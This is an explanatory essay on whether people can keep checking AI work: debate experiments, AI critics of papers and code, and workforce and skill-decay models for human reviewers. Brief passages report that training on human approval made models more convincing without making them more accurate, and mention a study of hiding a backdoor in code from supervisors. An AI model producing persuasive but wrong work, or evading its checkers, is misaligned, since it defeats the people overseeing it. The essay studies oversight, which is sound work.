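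Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about a story they couldn't see, after reading a debate between two models that could see it. The judges were right 88% of the time with the debate and 60% without it. But these judges mainly lacked information, which the debaters could quote to them, whereas a layperson checking a contract has the whole text and may still not understand it.

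*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing missing knowledge. The debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no text hidden from the judges. The judges were non-experts, and about half began with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. A single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, made no real difference (51% before and 49% after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, also found that debate helped and a single adviser did not.

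Judges who were right 58% of the time after a debate are a weak check, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. The published percentages imply that there were 92 judges, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. Combining several judges' votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy to 65%.

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, got 85% right before seeing any debate and 79% afterwards, a drop that could be chance. Someone who only wanted the right answer would have done better asking Claude Sonnet 4 than judging a debate. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust a model's direct answer, and 58% accuracy is a weak safeguard there.

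### Work that is better at convincing people

AI assistance also has to improve along with the models whose work it checks. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human approval, then asked people to evaluate the answers under a time limit. The training didn't make the answers more accurate, but it made people more likely to accept wrong ones, by about 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming problems. The study measured in people the danger that Wentworth and Christiano had argued about.

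AI critics may improve along with the models they check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that Saunders and colleagues found larger models' work harder to criticise, but also found larger models to be better critics. It also describes a 2025 study of four games, one of which involved hiding a backdoor in code. Debate did best among the methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger, so a critic that is good enough for current models may not be good enough for later ones.

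### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested more recent critics in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. In their study, 45 scientists spent a total of 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the papers' original reviewers and others from three AI models, which could also read the papers' code and supplementary files. The scientists also chose the best and weakest human reviewer for each paper.

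| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Weakest human reviewer | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. The instructions may have helped them. Each AI reviewer had to support its criticisms with quotations and could make at most five, which may have kept it to the major points. Human reviewers made about nine on average, in whatever form they liked.

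Roughly one AI criticism in six was wrong, and even specialists found it hard to identify the wrong ones. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but they rated most criticisms correct, and the published statistics imply that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. They agreed 60% of the time on how significant a criticism was, on a three-level scale. Someone who can't judge the science would therefore struggle to use a critic's list, even though each alleged fault comes with an explanation.

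### AI reviewers of code

Code might be easier, because a critic can demonstrate a fault by running the program. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 AI-written patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench tests, but 55 were judged wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes an AI code-review tool.

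Depending on the model and its effort setting, the reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, had a d′ of about 1.7. These figures may understate the reviewers' accuracy, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may require something that wasn't requested in the original bug report, so accepting the patch could have been reasonable. But a Claude model identified those 32 patches, and no person validated its judgement.

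Claude models also classified the reviewers' comments, again without human validation. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 had described the defect that made it wrong. A manager would have learned of the defect only by reading the comments as well as the verdict, and would still have had to decide whether the program needed to handle that case.

In 216 of 232 rejections, the reviewers gave an input with its output, or a command with its result, which someone with little programming skill might be able to repeat. But repeating a demonstration shows only that the program behaves as described. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 reported a real defect that the project's official fix also had. A non-expert who confirmed these demonstrations would have rejected sound work. To avoid that, the checker has to know what the program is supposed to do and which defects its users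 can tolerate.

Critics also depend on someone asking for the right kind of criticism. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used their company's software to prove that programs written by five older AI models had security flaws. They then asked each model to look for vulnerabilities in its own flawed code, and the models recognised 70 of the 89 flaws. Telling the models to write secure code had lowered the share of programs with flaws only from 65% to 61%. The human reviewers of the registration code also found far more flaws once the researchers told them to look for security problems.

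However, every program was flawed, so the false-alarm rate is unknown for both the 70 out of 89 result and Mistral Large's perfect score on its own 17 flaws.

### Critics that make the same mistakes

A model that reviews its own work may miss a fault for the same reason it made the fault. In Zietsman's test with the swapped fuel reserves, Claude reviewed the code five times and each time gave the swapped figures as the official rule. OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q, which runs on a Claude model, also missed the fault every time, but Google's Gemini always caught it. Zietsman scored the reviews by hand, though Claude had proposed the experiment's design.

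Someone who asked Claude five times would have received the same wrong answer each time, and the majority answer from all four tools was also wrong. But a careful checker would have seen from the tools' disagreement exactly which rule to look up. When all four tools missed the rule about diagnosis codes, there was no disagreement to prompt a check.

Kim and colleagues measured how often AI reviewers from different companies make the same criticism of a paper. When they paired criticisms from two AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs matched, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. GPT-5.4 decided which criticisms matched, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 164 pairs. Part of the gap arises because human reviewers wrote longer lists, which leaves more pairs that don't match. Still, a second AI reviewer probably adds less than a second human one.

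About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing the human reviewers had raised, and 82% of these were correct. But the three AI reviewers together raised only 59% of the human reviewers' criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported. The limit of five criticisms per AI reviewer probably explains some of these omissions. The scientists' comments suggest that the models also missed some because they often didn't know the methods and conventions of a particular subfield.

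Relying on the same AI critic can also make people's judgements more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small test in which four people who worked from the same AI critique scored a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The sample is too small to show whether the critique made the scores more similar, but an editor who saw four similar scores might mistake them for four independent opinions.

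### What the checker still has to do

A person who uses an AI critic also has to check the critic's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound assessments, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1.

When critics disagree, a non-expert checker faces a version of Goldman's problem of choosing between two experts. The choice is easier if the disagreement is about something the checker can look up or run, like the fuel rule. It is much harder if the critics agree on the facts but differ on whether a fault matters, as scientists often did about the criticisms in the *Nature* papers.

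Finding faults that no critic has raised takes the most skill, because the checker has to do it unaided. Reading the critic's list first may also lead the checker to look only for the faults it mentions. A lawyer can guard against this by working out what a lease needs before reading the critique, but a layperson can't.

These experiments don't show how much of the gap between non-experts and experts a good current AI critic could close. To find out, researchers could give active practitioners, lapsed ones and laypeople the same mixture of sound and faulty work, and give a random half of each group an AI critic. They would also need to score the critic alone, because in the experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, people improved a great deal with AI help but still did worse than the AI. Comparing only people with and without help would not have shown this.

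## Where will checkers come from if AI does the junior work?

Researchers who wanted to run that comparison today could easily find active practitioners. They might struggle in twenty years, because most experienced reviewers began with the kind of junior work that AI now does. The worry about future checkers has four steps:

1. Senior reviewers developed their judgement through years of junior production work.
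2. AI does much of that work more cheaply than juniors do.
3. Firms therefore hire fewer juniors.
4. Years later there are fewer senior reviewers, but more AI output to review.

The fall in junior hiring is the best-supported part of the argument, although researchers disagree about how much of it AI caused. Most senior reviewers started as producers, but that doesn't show they had to start that way. The shortage of reviewers is still a forecast.

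Something similar has happened in surgery. Yao describes research on surgical robots, which let an expert control the whole procedure from a console. Experts then needed less help from trainees, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to learn.

### A race between two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the worry into a mathematical model. It compares two costs:

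- cost to automate a task = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × recorded knowledge)
- cost to check the result = checker's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ checker's experience

The cost of automating work falls as companies add computing power or record more knowledge, and doubling both cuts it to a quarter. The cost of checking work depends on people's experience, which grows slowly. It is also higher when mistakes take longer to appear, because the checker is responsible for the work until then. By this reasoning, approving a will costs more than approving a web page, even if each takes an hour to read.

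Experience doesn't always make checking cheaper. If one expert works twice as fast as another but charges three times as much an hour, each check by the faster expert costs 50% more. When automation is cheap and checking costs more than a firm will pay, the firm has a reason to use the AI's work unchecked.

Catalini and colleagues call the loss of training the "missing junior loop" and describe it with an equation:

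change in experience = δ × (study)^γ × (junior work + σ × simulated practice)^(1 − γ) − d × experience

Study, junior work and simulated practice are amounts of time. δ is the speed of learning, and d is the share of existing experience that disappears each year. γ is the importance of theory, and σ is how closely simulated practice resembles real work; both are between 0 and 1. Because the equation multiplies study by practice, no amount of study makes up for having no practice.

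If theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5), nobody uses simulations, and AI takes over three-quarters of junior work, people gain experience half as fast, because the square root of a quarter is a half. In the long run, the stock of experience halves too. If AI takes over all the junior work, nobody gains experience, and at a loss of 5% a year the stock would halve in about 14 years.

The equation counts no learning from time spent checking, so it assumes that checkers need to produce work to gain experience. That assumption is too strong, because novices who only judged X-rays and were told the right answers got better at judging them. If checking with good feedback builds experience, the stock would fall more slowly, or perhaps not at all.

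Catalini and colleagues also describe a "codifier's curse". When an expert corrects an AI's mistake, the correction becomes an example for training the next model, so experts who check AI help to replace themselves. Experts might gain if they all refused this work, but one who refuses alone loses the fee, because the company can pay someone else.

If this process worked perfectly, it would end the shortage by making the experts unnecessary. But corrections cover only the problems that experts have already met, and a new statute or drug brings problems that have no corrections yet. As the number of experts falls, fewer people can supply corrections.

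### Why a firm might not train its own checkers

A law firm that expects to need reviewers in ten years could keep training juniors even if AI does their work better. But the economist Gary Becker explained that firms hesitate to pay for training in general skills, because a rival can hire the person afterwards and benefit just as much. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains how professional firms recovered the cost. A law firm could charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which covered the cost of training before the associate left. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm can no longer recover the cost this way.

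Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, analyze when training is still worthwhile. In their model, the apprentice has no money and so pays for training by working for less than the work is worth. Because the apprentice can leave at any time, the master passes on knowledge gradually to give them a reason to stay.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and the master keeps everything the apprentice produces during training. The apprentice stays only while the remaining training is worth waiting for, so the apprentice's output can't rise faster than 10% a year. The master chooses how much to teach at the start:

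| Apprentice's starting output, as a share of a graduate's | Length of training | Master's total gain today, in years of a graduate's output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 years | 2.3 |
| 37% | 10 years | 3.7 |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 1.8 |

The master gains most by starting the apprentice at about 37% (1/e) of a graduate's output. If AI alone produces less than that, the arrangement doesn't change. If AI alone produces 80%, an apprentice is useful only above that level, which leaves just over two years of training and halves the master's gain.

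AI can also make graduates more productive. If it doubled a graduate's output, the same AI alone would produce 40% as much as the graduate, and in this simplified version the master would gain about twice as much as before AI. Garicano and Rayo show that apprenticeships are at least as profitable as before whenever the ratio of a graduate's output to AI's is above e (about 2.72). They can still be profitable below it, as in this example, where the ratio is 2.5. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) suggests that companies estimate the ratio by comparing what a highly trained person produces using AI with what AI produces alone.

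Counting junior jobs might miss part of the damage. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who learn by working beside experts and become as good as their mentors. Suppose ten outstanding partners train four juniors each, and AI lets them manage with two. The other 20 juniors find jobs with weaker mentors, so junior employment doesn't change, but half as many people learn from the best. Output rises immediately, but later generations may improve more slowly. The effect reverses if AI saves the partners so much supervision that they can take on more projects and more juniors.

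Ide assumes that novices learn only by working with an expert, though extensions of the model relax this. Ide cites some evidence that mentors matter. In research at a large American firm, younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do and compared the top two-fifths with the rest. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10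 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

Young people's employment fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than because firms dismissed more. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work, young people's employment was flat or rising.

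Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that these patterns don't show how much AI caused. In a separate comparison, young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap was 15.2 points after they adjusted for remote work, and 8.0 points after they also adjusted for interest rates and the share of workers with degrees. With all three adjustments, the data are compatible with anything from 19 points less growth in the most exposed occupations to 3 points more. But AI may affect graduate jobs because they involve the written knowledge it learns from, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect.

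Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work explains more of the fall in the junior share of hires than AI does. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Jobs that people can do at home are mostly jobs that AI can help with, so researchers who look only at AI may mistake the effects of remote work for those of AI. When tested separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a similar fall in the junior share. When they were tested together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply, often to a level that could be chance.

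The timing also suggests that AI wasn't the only cause. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. Temple University (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI. Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z’s Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026) cites New York Fed research linking such jobs to as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic.

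These results conflict less than they seem. Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young employees up to mid-2026 and found that the gap kept widening. Remote work could have started the decline, and AI could have added to it. Lambert and Schindler say their findings don't rule out strong effects of AI on jobs.

A graduate whom nobody hires misses the training whether the cause is remote work or AI, so the cause matters to the supply of checkers mainly because it affects the remedy. Lambert and Schindler are fairly optimistic about remote work, since managers can learn to supervise juniors at a distance. They think policymakers would have to do something more dramatic if AI were the main cause. Remote work may also slow the learning of juniors who do get jobs, which employment figures don't show.

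Some employers say AI has changed whom they want to hire. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Clark did not say in that remark that Anthropic had stopped hiring juniors, so the headline goes further than he did. Such a change is also likely to affect AI companies sooner than most employers.

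### When mentors become checkers

Keeping the junior positions doesn't guarantee that juniors learn. Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source software with volunteer mentors, and some later become mentors. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 194 replies on the programme's private mailing list for mentors and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators.

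Mentors said they could no longer judge newcomers by their work. One chose an applicant whose proposal looked right, then found that the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another received 5,000 lines at a time from contributors who expected a review within two days. When that mentor asked why they had made a change, they replied with an AI-generated answer. Mentors spent time checking code and enforcing rules about AI when they would rather have been teaching. One organisation withdrew from the programme because it couldn't cope.

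This suggests that a shortage of checkers can make itself worse. Mentors who are busy checking train fewer people, and fewer of those people go on to mentor others. The study can't show how common this is, because a mailing list attracts people with complaints and the researchers didn't interview the newcomers. Three of the researchers work for Google, which runs the programme.

Some mentors checked newcomers' work and taught them at the same time. They asked newcomers to explain what they had done and how they had tested it, and treated it as a warning when someone couldn't answer. Others watched applicants write code on a shared screen. Both methods take time, but a mentor who asks why someone chose a design also learns what that person needs to be taught.

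### Could juniors learn faster with AI?

A firm that needs fewer juniors might still produce enough reviewers if AI helped each junior learn faster. Yao mentions a call-centre study in which an AI assistant helped novices most. When the assistant stopped working, people who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it, so they had apparently learned something. But handling chats quickly is a very different skill from spotting a bad contract.

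Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data didn't show who used AI, so the study looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users after ChatGPT's release, those with stronger signs improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain.

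Users who had also reached elite contests that ban AI showed no clear slowdown. Among people who started programming in the AI era and reached the international university finals, a bigger shift towards the AI-like pattern went with higher team scores, though this could be chance (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that people who use AI to practise more can pass contests without it, while the contests screen out those who use it to avoid practice. But good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, and nobody assigned people to practise one way or the other.

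These results agree with Shen and Tamkin's trial, in which how programmers used AI mattered more than whether they had it. Employers could test juniors without AI to find out which ones are learning. Faster learning might not make firms more willing to train, though, because in Garicano and Rayo's model a shorter apprenticeship gives the firm less time to profit from the apprentice's work.

### Could practice replace junior work?

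Catalini and colleagues' main remedy is simulated practice, in which AI creates realistic cases for people to work on. They expect it to be better than learning on the job because each learner would get cases suited to them, but they don't test this. In their equation, an hour of practice with σ = 0.5 replaces half an hour of real work.

Chess is an encouraging precedent. Yao cites research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. But the computer replaced the opponent, so players still had to find their own moves, and the result of each game was clear. A simulated contract, like the plant simulators Bainbridge discussed, can include only faults someone has thought of.

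Simulations also don't solve Becker's problem. A junior doing exercises doesn't earn money for the firm as one doing real work does, and a rival can still hire that person afterwards. Garicano points to Singapore, where the government refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training, and suggests that competing firms share the cost of training. Trainees could also agree to work for less after they qualify, but Kellogg Insight notes that this is costly for them. Universities could do more of the training before firms hire anyone, which would move the cost to students or taxpayers.

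### Could AI improve before reviewers run out?

The number of reviewers changes slowly. Suppose it takes ten years to train a reviewer, who then works for 30 years, and that from now on each year's intake of trainees is 19% smaller than today's. The number of reviewers wouldn't fall for ten years, and would be about 6% lower after 20 years and 19% lower after 40. Even if nobody entered training from now on, two-thirds of the reviewers would remain after 20 years. AI might well need much less checking by then.

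The delay also makes relying on this risky. A firm that stopped training juniors and found after 15 years that AI still needed expert checking would have to wait ten more years for its first new reviewers. It is also hard to establish that the checking is no longer needed, since a second, similar AI might miss the same mistakes as the first.

A shortage could also arrive much sooner if demand for review grows. If AI doubled the amount of work that needed an expert's approval and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each reviewer would have half as much time per item. Google Summer of Code mentors had this problem before the supply of mentors had time to shrink. Better AI would help by making fewer mistakes, but it would also produce more work, and a firm can add computing power far faster than it can train a reviewer.

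## How many people must keep production skills?

A firm that wants enough reviewers in ten years has to decide how many people to train now. The number depends on how much of the AI's output people must read, how often they must catch an error, how fast their skill fades, how long training takes, and whether work can wait when something breaks.

### An invented translation company

Suppose a company's AI translates 10,000 documents a day, and reviewers read a fifth of them. If each reviewer checks ten a day, the company needs 200 reviewers. If reviewers also spend a tenth of their time translating without AI, to stay in practice, it needs about 222 (200 ÷ 0.9). If 10% leave each year, the company has to replace about 22 people a year. If training takes five years, it needs about 111 trainees at any time, or about 333 people in all.

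This assumes that every trainee finishes. If a tenth of trainees quit each year, about 38 people would have to start each year, and about 154 would be in training.

All these figures are invented, but they show how much each input matters. The company needs reviewers and trainees in proportion to the amount of reading, so it would need half as many of both if software could reliably check half of the documents, such as forms made up of names and numbers. If training took ten years instead of five, it would need the same number of reviewers but twice as many trainees.

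A large group of checkers can still have too few people in one role. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference that received 60% more papers in 2025 than in 2024. The number of reviewers more than doubled that year, when ICLR first required authors to review. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 32%, so each chair had about 14 papers instead of 12. Similarly, the translation company could have plenty of people who check French but only one who checks Finnish.

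### What sampling can and cannot catch

Suppose 100 of each day's 10,000 documents contain a serious error, and a reviewer who reads a faulty document notices the error 70% of the time. The 100 errors might be unrelated, or the AI might be making the same mistake 100 times, such as mistranslating one legal term.

| Share of documents read | Reviewers, including practice time | Trainees | Unrelated errors caught each day, out of 100 | Chance of catching a repeated mistake at least once that day |
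|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,111 | 556 | 70 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 5 | 222 | 111 | 14 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 56 | 28 | 3 or 4 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 6 | Fewer than 1 | 50% |

Sampling does little to stop unrelated errors. When reviewers read a fifth of the documents, 86 of the 100 errors reach customers. But reviewers are very likely to catch a repeated mistake in a small sample, and the company can then search for the other copies. Reading even 1% of the documents would give them a 97% chance of catching such a mistake within a five-day week.

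This works only if the reviewers can recognise the mistake. If none of them can, reading all 10,000 documents wouldn't help.

Sampling also gives little protection against rare but severe errors. If one document a day contains a dangerous drug dose, a one-in-five sample has only a 14% chance of catching it. The company could do better by reading all of the riskiest documents, provided someone can identify them. If 500 of the documents were medical, reviewers could read them all and still have time for about 16% of the rest.

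Having two people read each document would raise the share of errors caught from 70% to 91% if they missed errors independently. It would also double the number of reviewers needed.

### How many of them have to translate?

Whether all 333 people need production skill depends on which of the three claims about practice is true. If checkers must practise now, the 222 reviewers have to keep translating and the 111 trainees have to learn. If they only need to have practised in the past, qualified reviewers can stop translating. The company then needs 200 reviewers and 100 trainees, and only the trainees have to translate regularly. If knowledge is enough, reviewers don't need to translate at all, though the company would still want some translators to write specifications and prepare faulty examples for training.

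The company might also want people who could take over from the AI. If each person can translate four documents a day, 222 reviewers could produce 888, about 9% of the usual output, and would have no time left for checking. Keeping the 2,500 translators needed to replace the AI completely would defeat the purpose of using it, so the company has to decide which documents matter most. Gaube and colleagues call for a similar discussion about where society wants to spend time and money to keep the skills that oversight requires.

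### A better checker and a weaker reserve

The company could reduce the amount of reading by having a second AI check every translation. Gan and Gan ask what happens to reviewers' skill when such a checker works well for a long time and then fails, for example because it goes offline or the documents change in ways it can't handle.

In their mathematical model, evidence from different sources adds up:

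d′² = 0.25 + human skill + the automated checker's contribution

The 0.25 is what people could manage without training for the task. Human skill shrinks by 15% each period unless the organisation renews it by training people or having them do some of the routine work. The organisation sets practice and training to minimise their combined cost plus the harm from missed errors, knowing that the checker will be down for a fifth of the time in the long run. Reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound items throughout.

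Gan and Gan compare three organisations that differ only in how good their automated checker is. Each has just gone a long time without a failure, which is when an organisation has let its skill fall furthest.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
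| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These values come from a simulation whose inputs Gan and Gan chose for illustration rather than estimated from data. The table therefore shows how a better checker could leave an organisation less prepared, but not how large the effect is in any real organisation.

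The organisation with the strongest checker has a reason to spend less on practice. By the formula, one more unit of skill would raise its hit rate only from 99.3% to 99.5% while the checker works. With the weakest checker and the same low level of skill, the extra unit would raise the hit rate from 53% to 64%. The unit would be valuable during a failure, when it would raise the hit rate from 21.5% to 37%, but a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period. Over the long run, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest. But during failures it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%.

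An organisation could instead set a minimum, such as always being able to catch half of the errors without the checker. In the model, this adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations already have enough skill. With the strongest checker it raises costs by about 15%, but the total is still a third lower than with the middle checker. The organisation would therefore do better to use the strongest checker and pay for practice than to avoid it for fear of losing skill.

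An organisation has less reason to pay to maintain its reviewers' skills if other people suffer most of the harm from missed errors. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of that harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. A translation company whose clients pay for its mistakes might let its reviewers' skills decline for the same reason.

The main result depends on human skill and the automated checker being substitutes, meaning that a better checker makes extra skill less useful while the checker is working. Gan and Gan show that this always holds in their model if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. At lower rates, a weak checker and human skill can reinforce each other. In real work, some tools may also make expert interpretation more valuable, and training could replace the practice that a tool takes away.

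The model also assumes that errors are no more likely during a failure than at other times. An attacker who knew about the failure would wait for it. The organisation with the strongest checker would then miss 78.5% of errors, compared with the 8.8% average.

Gan and Gan propose testing the prediction by giving teams a checking tool in random order, then measuring how many errors each team finds without it.

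### Why training can't wait for the failure

People who start training after the checker fails will be too late to help with the first decisions, so Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation needs at the start of a failure. Suppose it needs a skill of 1 throughout, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training starts to count after four periods. The existing reviewers have to cover the first four periods on their own. If they start at 1, their skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 in the fourth period. To still have 1 in that period, they have to start with 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.372.

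The general rule is:

starting skill = required skill ÷ (share that survives each period)^(periods before training counts − 1)

If training took eight periods to take effect, the organisation would need to start with about 2.09. It would need less if trainees were already due to finish during the failure, or if checking by hand maintained people's skills.

The rule's arithmetic for skill also applies to a workforce that shrinks at a steady rate. Suppose the translation company has no trainees and suddenly needs 222 reviewers for the five years it takes to train new ones. If 10% leave each year, it must start with 222 ÷ 0.9⁴, or about 339 reviewers. That is slightly more than the 333 people it would have had with trainees, so cutting the trainees doesn't reduce the number of people the company needs for the same protection.

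The skill needed also rises sharply with the required detection rate. In Gan and Gan's model, catching 50% of errors without the checker takes a skill of 2.46, catching 90% takes 8.31, and catching 99% takes 15.5.

A company would struggle to measure how fast its reviewers' skill fades. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. This error is too large for the test to detect the loss of skill that the organisation with the middle checker would see in one period without practice or training. The company would have to use many more items, wait longer between tests or combine the results of many reviewers.

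### If the work can wait

An organisation that can safely postpone decisions needs a smaller reserve, and sometimes none. A client might wait two weeks for the translation of a lease, but a hospital patient needs discharge instructions today. The length of each failure matters as well as the total time lost. A checker that fails for an hour and a half every working day and one that fails for ten weeks a year are both down about a fifth of working hours. The translation company could hold documents back during the short failures, but it would need reviewers for the long one.

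If the work can't wait, reviewers could flag items more readily during a failure. In the model, letting them flag 20% of sound items instead of 5% raises the hit rate from 50.0% to 78.9% for the organisation with the middle checker, and from 21.5% to 50.6% for the one with the strongest. But if the translation company's reviewers still read 2,000 documents a day, 1,980 of them sound, they would flag about 396 sound documents instead of 99. If rechecking a flagged document takes as long as the first check, the company would need about 30 more reviewers.

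### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

Some professions already have to practise a minimum amount. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require nuclear power reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep their licences active. During these shifts, they must hold a licensed post on the crew and be responsible for its duties, so watching a colleague work isn't enough. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before working alone again.

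The operators' minimum is 56 to 60 hours a quarter, about 11% of a full-time job, which is close to the tenth of their time that the hypothetical translators spend practising. But the operators spend those hours doing their normal job, while the translators would be practising something that AI usually does for them.

Hours alone don't show that someone can handle an emergency, so operators must also pass an operating test every year and a written exam as part of a programme that lasts up to two years. Every year they practise responding to faults they may never meet on an ordinary shift, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and they can do this on a simulator.

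For airline pilots, the minimum in eCFR's *Pilot qualification* is three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Pilots can do these in an approved simulator. Those who miss the minimum must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. During the pandemic, many domestic pilots went to simulators to meet the requirement, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*

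Three landings may not maintain the skills that fade fastest. The Boeing 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested could still control the aircraft but struggled to navigate without the flight computer, and landings give little practice at that. The rule also doesn't require pilots to fly any particular amount by hand. Gan and Gan report that the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency wasn't well placed to know how often pilots did so.

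Gan and Gan suggest that organisations using AI copy the structure of the reactor rules. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without AI, take regular tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The organisation would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch, not on a set number of hours. That seems better than copying the reactor operators' seven shifts, since nothing suggests that translators or radiologists lose skill at the same rate as they do.

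### Competence in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers but sets no minimum number of people who must keep production skills. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override their output and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

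Neither article explains how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or requires testing whether they can still find errors without AI. An employer could choose an experienced doctor who meets the requirement when appointed, and the doctor's skill could fade over the next five years without any obvious breach of a specific rule. A regulator might argue that the doctor no longer had the "necessary competence", but would need evidence of what the job requires and how much skill the doctor had lost.

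The Act requires more than one checker in one case. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police and border control. The requirement doesn't specify how much practice the checkers need.

Employers have more time than they expected to work out how many people must keep production skills. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

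In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends that AI systems include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test overseers (AESIA, 2025). In its example, an AI that manages an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose. The doctor has to notice the error and give the right dose, which tests both checking and production.

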